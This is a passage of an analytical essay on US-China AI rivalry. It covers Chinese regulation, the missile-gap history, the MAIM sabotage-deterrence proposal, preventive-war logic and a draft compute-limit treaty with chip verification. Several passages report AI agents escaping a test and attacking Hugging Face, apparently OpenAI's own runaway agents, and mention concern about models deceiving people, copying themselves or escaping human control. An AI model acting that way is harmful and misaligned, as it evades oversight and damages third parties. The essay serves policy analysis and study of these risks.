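### What China requires

China had been regulating generative AI, which produces text and images, for seventeen months when Sacks wrote "Obviously not". China now has three main sets of binding rules.

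| Chinese rules | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative AI services** | August 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms |
| **Content labelling** | September 2025 | Visible labels on AI-made content, with a hidden marker in the file |
| **Human-like interaction services** | July 2026 | Safeguards for chatbots that act as companions |

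The security assessment is a real hurdle. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample of them acceptably. Most of these risks concern what the model says, such as calls to overthrow the government, discrimination or breaches of copyright. Abiri cites Baidu, which had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while officials assessed it. Approvals later became quicker, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 services.

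China's draft rules for companion chatbots, published in December 2025, required providers to remind people that they were talking to a machine and have a human step in if a user threatened suicide. Shortly before the final version took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents. American companies faced no federal rule of this kind.

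Trump's claim is closest to the truth on catastrophic risk. None of the three sets of rules limits how powerful a model may be, or requires a developer to show before release that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon. They also don't cover models used only inside a company, where the most dangerous systems will probably appear first. The 2024 standard tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it sets no test for any of this. In September 2026 China's internet regulator updated its safety framework, which is guidance, to stress the need to monitor whether AI could escape human control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

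California has stricter rules on catastrophic AI risk than China does. Its 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days. Trump's December 2025 order targeted state laws like this one.

China has also weakened rules in order to compete. The draft of its 2023 measures would have required every service to get approval in advance, but the final version dropped this requirement for most services. Reuters called the result "far less onerous", and Abiri takes it as a sign that a milder form of the American argument influenced Beijing. The Chinese government gave up procedures that slowed developers but kept its control over political content, which it evidently thought was worth some delay.

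### Beijing's refusal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back.

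Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion, because he also wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese developers. A government could share his fears and still refuse a plan under which American companies slow down while in the lead and China loses access to chips. China's leaders do fear AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay that same weekend listing six principal risks, including a threat to the regime itself.

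Other Chinese objections had little to do with Amodei's terms. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (*South China Morning Post*, cited in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Opponents of regulation in either country could use such remarks as proof that the other will never hold back, with Americans quoting Gao and Chinese quoting Trump. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who wanted safeguards.

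### Whether China is in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of the two countries racing for decisive dominance through AI is largely untrue. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a statement of this view: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." According to the same passage, the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

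The evidence for this comes mostly from Chinese policy. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors points out in Transformer that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and is about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's government has also not pooled the country's chips in a single project, which it would probably have to do to build AGI itself.

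Some of the evidence that China isn't racing is weaker than it looks. The American government hasn't gathered its chips into one project either, and few people conclude that America isn't racing. Transformer also compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The heads of Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have all said they want to build AGI. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", in a translation that Abiri quotes.

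Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing has no crash programme for superintelligence. But an American official might still oppose regulation because he worries that China will lead in ordinary AI, or that a Chinese company will reach superintelligence while developing commercial chatbots. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a crash programme could help to cause one.

### The missile gap

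American politicians have relied on overestimates of a rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Politicians and journalists soon warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force, which stood to get most of the new American missiles, produced the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which were competing for the same money, produced lower ones.

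John F. Kennedy warned the Senate about the missile gap in 1958 and campaigned on it in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because American spy planes had found so few Soviet missiles, but he wouldn't publish the secret evidence. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. The White House disowned the remark, and the next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles and submarines.

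McNamara conceded in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. By then the Soviets were building quickly too, and by about 1970 they had more long-range land-based missiles than the Americans.

The AI industry has an interest in high estimates, as the Air Force did. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*. AI companies have also used the race with China to argue against copyright rules, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to neglect safety.

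Unlike in the 1950s, anyone can check the rival's progress by testing the models that Chinese companies release, and those models really are only months behind American ones. Americans are more likely to be wrong about how little China regulates AI and how badly it wants superintelligence, which they can't check by testing a model.

### What rules cost

Nobody has measured how much safety rules slow frontier developers. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the European Union's planned AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The think tank assumed that compliance would add 17 per cent to all spending on AI. The researchers who produced that figure objected that it applied only to high-risk uses, and only to companies with no existing quality controls.

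Abiri offers evidence that good regulation can speed companies up, but most of it comes from industries other than AI. Financial start-ups that tested products under the British regulator's supervision won approval 40 per cent faster and attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which companies to admit, so they may have been better companies anyway. The median review time for American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines. This is a good reason to fund regulators properly, but it doesn't show how fast drug companies would be without a regulator. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors called for clear rules, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that America's banking reforms after the 2008 crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year, with small banks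 hit hardest.

If testing and paperwork take up 2 per cent of a developer's effort and slow its progress in proportion, the developer loses about a week a year. At that rate, a country with a seven-month lead would take almost thirty years to lose it. A licence that held up each new model for six months could slow a developer far more, though it might delay release more than research. Baidu kept working while it waited for approval of ERNIE Bot, and announced a much stronger version seven weeks after the public launch. The company still lost months of revenue and of learning from its users.

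Some rules would help the country that adopts them whatever its rival does. If a spy copies the best American model, China gains in a day what might otherwise take it seven months to develop. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum, and the company did not tell the FBI, according to *The New York Times*. Strict security does slow research, because engineers work less freely on isolated computers, but people who fear a Chinese lead should be the first to accept the delay. Incident reporting is even less of a burden. If one company's agents escape from a test, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face, a prompt and confidential report lets other companies fix the same weakness before their own agents escape.

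Trump's order of 2 June 2026 called for both less regulation and the protection of American technology from "theft by adversaries", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The government was to provide this protection by working "collaboratively with the private sector". It has not required the leading laboratories to have strong security, although the fear of China supports that rule more clearly than any other it could impose.

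## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that is losing the race and doesn't trust the leading country can try to sabotage that country's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. They reasoned that if every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, no state will attempt one.

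### How the threat is meant to work

If the United States were about to build superintelligence, China and Russia would have two reasons to stop the project. The United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage over them if it kept control of the system, and if it lost control, they would be in danger along with everyone else. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

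Rivals also have the means to stop a state's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A state would start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough.

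Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that the great powers were already approaching this situation, though nobody had negotiated it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that it was unclear whether this was a prediction or a recommendation. In a comment under their essay, a defender of MAIM conceded this and separated the two. The prediction is that states can watch and cripple one another's largest AI projects, and will want to. The recommendation is that they keep those projects vulnerable, even if that means agreeing not to protect them too well.

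### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear deterrence meets four conditions that are much harder to meet with AI.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can see the forbidden act** | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight | Progress happens inside computers |
| **The line is clear** | A country has launched missiles or it hasn't | AI takes over research gradually |
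| **The response works** | Enough weapons survive to devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only cause a delay |
| **The response doesn't start a war** | The war has already started | Sabotage could start one |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by the standards of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, while sabotage stops a project before it finishes, so MAIM doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. They are right about that, but a state still has to notice a rival's project, decide that it has gone too far, and stop it without starting a war.

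Noticing the project is difficult even if its data centre is visible from space, because the building doesn't reveal how capable the AI inside is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence altogether, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can become much more capable after its training ends. Foreign spies would have to judge this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause a mistaken attack, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM gives states a reason to fix it by opening up their projects.

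Their proposed line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. Companies are more likely to cross this line gradually than all at once. If AI does 60 per cent of a laboratory's research this year and 70 per cent next year, a rival has no obvious reason to attack in any particular month. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. MIRI adds that a recursion may be the last step before superintelligence, so a rival that waits for it has almost no time left. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the gap between the two at months to years.

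They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas with AI the two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened.

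### What sabotage could achieve

Sabotage is also unlikely to stop an AI project for good. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they can go back to an earlier copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects. MIRI's analyst had never seen this halt AI development, though he says the sample is small.

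Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a good objection in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it refused and its rival attacked, so it might as well continue and hope the attack never comes.

Suppose a finished project is worth 10 to a state, the work costs 1 whether or not it succeeds, and giving up is worth 0. The state will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent. If the rival also promises punishment worth 9 on top of the sabotage, the chance needed to deter the state falls to about 47 per cent. MIRI also concludes that threatening the project alone is too weak a deterrent, so governments would have to threaten things other than AI, which is much more dangerous.

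Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it never stops a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage may choose less provocative methods, and it has to divert money from research to protection. If it builds fortified sites and refuses to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage is stronger if the aim is only to keep the competitors level. China trails by an average of seven months, so delaying American projects by that long would erase the American lead. *Against racing to AGI* expects deterrence to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently, and sees this as an advantage because the two sides would hold each other back instead of spurring each other on. However, it warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

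### Would sabotage start a war?

MAIM depends on sabotage not escalating, but a government can threaten to retaliate for sabotage as it can for any other attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders believed this threat, they might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could then ignore their threat to sabotage its AI project.

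Threats of physical attack are even harder to make credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each side would also watch the other so anxiously that a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" could result. Most frontier training happens in a few giant data centres, so a saboteur might not need to hit hundreds of targets, but the threat of attack would give developers a strong reason to spread training across more sites.

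Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with RAND about who the aggressor is. They think trying to dominate everyone through superintelligence is the aggressive act, and sabotaging that attempt is self-defence. Most people today consider a training run normal and a missile strike on a data centre outrageous, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand the stakes, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

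Norms may well change, but both sides would have to change them in the same way. Beijing could try to justify sabotage by citing Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote. However, the slogan is about AI in general, while Hendrycks and Khoja's argument covers only superintelligence. It is very hard to imagine an American president accepting a Chinese attack on an OpenAI data centre as self-defence.

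### When striking first looks rational

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. It is the violent form of the commitment problem, in which a rising state can't make a believable promise about how it will use its growing power. Superintelligence would be an extreme case, because the weaker state might never get another chance to resist.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing for decisive superiority can avoid the risk of war only if its rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean, if it keeps the project secret, or if its rivals think they can still win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. The third condition depends on a close race, which the leader could easily lose.

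They don't expect a rival to begin with an all-out nuclear attack, which would be suicidal. It might instead risk a limited strike with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons. Having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker could hope that the response would be limited too.

A simple comparison shows what such a bet requires. Let *a* be the chance that the rival's project will lead to domination if nobody interferes, and *D* the harm that this would do. A strike stops the project with probability *s* and causes a major war with probability *w*, at a cost of *W*. Waiting has an expected cost of *aD*. Striking has an expected cost of *a*(1 − *s*)*D* + *wW*. Striking is therefore better when

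*asD* > *wW*.

Suppose domination by the rival and a major war are equally bad, and a strike has an even chance of working. A government that puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent should strike only if the risk of war is below 10 per cent. If it puts the chance of domination at 90 per cent, that limit rises to 45 per cent. If a major war would be twice as bad as domination, both limits halve. The government has to estimate the chance of domination from intelligence about the rival's AI, which everyone expects to be poor.

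Rendall and colleagues treat war as one of three risks of racing, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. They give several reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials with no experience of it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either one going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

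They nevertheless think it could happen, especially if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The comparison is useful because those missiles didn't give the Soviet Union anything close to decisive superiority, so a government may take terrible risks to counter a much smaller threat than that. But John F. Kennedy had photographs of the launch sites, and he could choose a blockade over an air strike. A president with only an intelligence report about a laboratory's progress would have much weaker evidence and couldn't stop that progress with a blockade.

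China and the United States might fight over Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, even if AI did not exist, which makes the danger less hypothetical. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China would gain little by destroying a few American data centres if Americans could still buy replacement chips, but a war over Taiwan could cut off that supply. The war would also cut China off from chips and a large part of its trade.

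A race could also put pressure on the people who control nuclear weapons. Several governments have pledged that humans will keep control of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would comply. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead, as a precedent for automation. Such a system might tempt a country that was falling behind. But they also note that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, which would weaken the main motive for preventive war.

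There is less historical evidence for preventive war between nuclear powers than the theory suggests. Rendall and colleagues cite research showing that states have fought such wars when they feared a rival's growing power. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only America had the bomb. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, and Lyndon Johnson decided against it shortly before China's first test. The United States was much stronger than its rival in both cases, but it could also expect its own weapons to deter the new nuclear power afterwards, while a country facing superintelligence might not be able to count on deterrence.

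### Evidence from 2026

Data centres have become targets in war. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost service, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions. The strikes support MAIM's assumption that large commercial data centres are easy to damage. They are weak evidence about deterrence between great powers, because the sites provided ordinary computing services and the countries involved were already fighting.

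The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that attacks can also be hard to attribute. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since the fear of sabotage deters a project no matter who the saboteur would be. That is true of deterrence, but a victim that wants to retaliate will still look for a culprit. If runaway American agents had damaged a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing could have mistaken the accident for a deliberate first step in escalation.

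By May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, which it would hardly have done if it expected to have to destroy China's AI projects. Neither side seems to expect sudden defeat. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

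This counts against the claim that MAIM already exists. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which the threat is supposed to prevent. Secret sabotage may be under way, but a threat deters only people who have noticed it, and the companies and Trump both talk as if nobody would interfere.

Some critics doubt that the moment for sabotage will ever come. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effects on strategy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is right, states have much less reason to attack preventively, though leaders who wrongly expected a sudden leap could still do so.

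### Enforcing a treaty, or driving projects into hiding

The threat of sabotage might be more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals won't agree to a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. No court or police force can enforce such a halt, but the other party to the treaty might be able to by threatening sabotage.

The threat of sabotage could turn the prisoner's dilemma described earlier into a trust dilemma. In that example, joint restraint is worth 4 to each state, a joint race 2, racing alone 5 and being cheated 0, so each state does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. The payoffs change if a compliant state has an even chance of discovering its rival's breakout and disabling it. If it succeeds, the cheat gets 1 and the compliant state gets 3. Cheating is then worth 3 on average and being cheated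 1.5, so each state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of complying.

The threat works only if the honest state would carry it out. In the example, that state gains 3 by disabling the project. If the attack carried a 10 per cent chance of a war in which the state lost more than 30, it would do better to put up with the cheating, and a rival that knew this could ignore the threat.

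The same threat could also make a treaty harder to verify. According to the MAIM proposal, states can use the threat of attack to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to see what its rival is doing, and can't make a precise threat until it does. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI compares to blackmail. States have good reason to resist blackmail, and any access they granted under it would be hard to trust.

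Inspection is also more dangerous if the inspector's government plans sabotage, which in Coe and Vaynman's terms lowers the amount of inspection a state can safely allow. Under a treaty enforced by sabotage, each side would therefore have to agree to show its rival where to strike.

A state threatened with sabotage may respond by hiding its work, as Iraq did. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Frontier AI is harder to hide than Iraq's programme was, at least while it needs enormous data centres. But Rendall and colleagues already expect racing to promote secrecy, and Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call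 this strategy risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than badly coordinated MAIM.

MAIM's supporters want governments to avoid this by leaving their projects exposed to sabotage, which conflicts with the need to prevent theft. A laboratory can't easily keep out spies who want to copy its model while remaining open to those who want to damage it, and some thieves may be criminals or terrorists whom no threat of sabotage would deter.

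Mazarr's alternative has a similar drawback. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they hide, disperse and defend their data centres in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. A country whose data centres can survive an attack has less reason to panic. But a later limit on AI would be hardest to check if data centres were hidden and scattered.

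MIRI proposes moving the line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Outsiders can see these long before anyone knows what a model can do, and a government that found a violation would have months to respond instead of days. But both countries would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, agree on a limit on chips, and let someone count them.

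## Proposals for a slowdown treaty that both sides can check

In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work on frontier AI asked the American government to help create a way to slow it down. Other researchers had already drafted a treaty to do this, with limits on training compute and rules for inspectors. Such a treaty is safe to sign only if each side would notice cheating in time to respond. The time available would depend on how many chips a cheating state could hide and how efficiently it could use them.

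### Calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, in an open letter that drew over 30,000 signatures. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, as Roussel and colleagues recount. It pointed to Alibaba's plans to build superintelligence. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but not against a treaty that would stop Alibaba too.

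Employees of the leading AI companies published the new letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed it on the first day, and the programmer Willison later put the number at 1,324. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop those tools, since society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

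The letter's signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* and the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* both note that they called for neither a stop nor a pause, though thezvi would go somewhat further himself. Fortune suggests that the wording may be cautious because of the companies' dealings with regulators, since export controls had taken Anthropic's newest models offline for several weeks. The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which also describes a growing consensus in the industry that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

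In September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Companies would struggle to arrange this without governments, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, and only Beijing can bind Chinese companies.

### A treaty already on paper

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools without describing them, but several groups have tried to describe them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It proposes a halt that could last for decades, during which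 people could keep using existing AI.

The main limits apply to the compute in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No permission needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned |
| **Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP** | Banned |

A technical body could make exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars.

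The ban starts at a low threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest run of 2025 used about 500 times the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. At the costs DeepSeek published for V3, renting chips for a run at the threshold would cost about $2 million, which many companies and universities could afford. The treaty would therefore have to police far more than the giant data centres that Katzke and Futerman had in mind when they argued that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI.

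Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them.

The draft contains two timetables for registering these groups of chips. Article V gives countries 120 days to register and move all of them. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect to register those above 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but allow two years for the smallest. They calculate that 100 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days. On the slower timetable, someone with slightly fewer than 100 chips could therefore exceed the treaty's main limit several times before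 having to register.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. Other countries could join, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that didn't. All members would also have to ban research into better AI chips and more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI.

A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that they can't readily find a requirement this strong in earlier treaties. I also doubt that states would accept it, because a government leaving over a rival's cheating would have to disarm before it could respond. I know of no great power that has accepted such terms.

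### Counting chips and confirming where they are

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic method of checking in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and the developer keeps a record of the whole run. An inspector can pick a few chips at random and repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it produces the same snapshot.

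Later researchers have added other kinds of evidence, because any single check might fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

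Under the MIRI draft, each country would first declare to the technical body where its large groups of chips are and the number and type of chips in each, then update the list every 90 days. Officials would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records. This should work well for Nvidia's chips but less well for Huawei's, because the Chinese government could influence what Huawei reports.

Inspectors can confirm a chip's location by visiting the site and checking serial numbers. The chip could also help confirm its own location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software that works on this principle. Scher and colleagues think such software would help against private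 smugglers but don't expect it to withstand a determined government.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could still be training a banned model. Inspectors could find some evidence of this from outside the chips, for example by measuring electricity use. They could also insist on slow connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Or they could ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

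The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Cameras and seals would work in a data centre too, but a camera can only show that nobody has moved a chip, not what the chip is calculating.

Chips with built-in compliance checks would solve this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-detecting case. The processor could prove that the chip had followed the rules, or stop it from breaking them. This technology does not exist yet. Commercial chips have some of the necessary security features, but Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers designed these features to resist much less dangerous attackers and often rush them to market.

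Each government would also suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build their own guarantee processor, and that every device contain both. If the two processors ever gave different results, the device would lock. The second processor might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Factories would also need monitoring, including close testing of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone tampered with 1,000 devices, testing at this rate would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would exceed 99 per cent.

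| Task | What exists | What people have only designed |
|---|---|---|
| **Count chips** | Manufacturers' sales records | A shared international register |
| **Confirm locations** | Site visits, satellite images, optional software | Location checks that can withstand a government |
| **Check use** | Cameras, seals, power and network meters | Chips that can prove what they have calculated |
| **Find undeclared sites** | Satellites, electricity data, spies | Rapid inspections under an AI treaty |
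| **Protect whistleblowers** | Some national laws | A shared reporting channel and promised asylum |

Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chip security that a government could not secretly defeat. Until then, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Each government would assume the other had left something off its list. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in the country are.

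Large data centres need heavy power lines and cooling, so Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find any with more than about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

If a country suspected a site, it could request a "challenge inspection". The other country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness, similar to the Soviet veto over investigations of biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no member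 requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries keep spying on each other. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Each could also learn something from the other's refusal to open a site, though a government might refuse just to protect unrelated secrets.

Whistleblowers could report what satellites can't detect. Under the draft, members may not punish them or their families or use secrecy contracts to silence them, and other countries must offer them asylum. A large secret project would need researchers, technicians and builders, any of whom might be frightened of what they were making. But the Soviet germ weapons programme had been running for about fifteen years before a defector revealed its scale. Reporting a secret project would also be much riskier in China than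 in California, so Beijing could expect to learn of American cheating sooner than Washington would learn of Chinese cheating.

### How long a breakout would take

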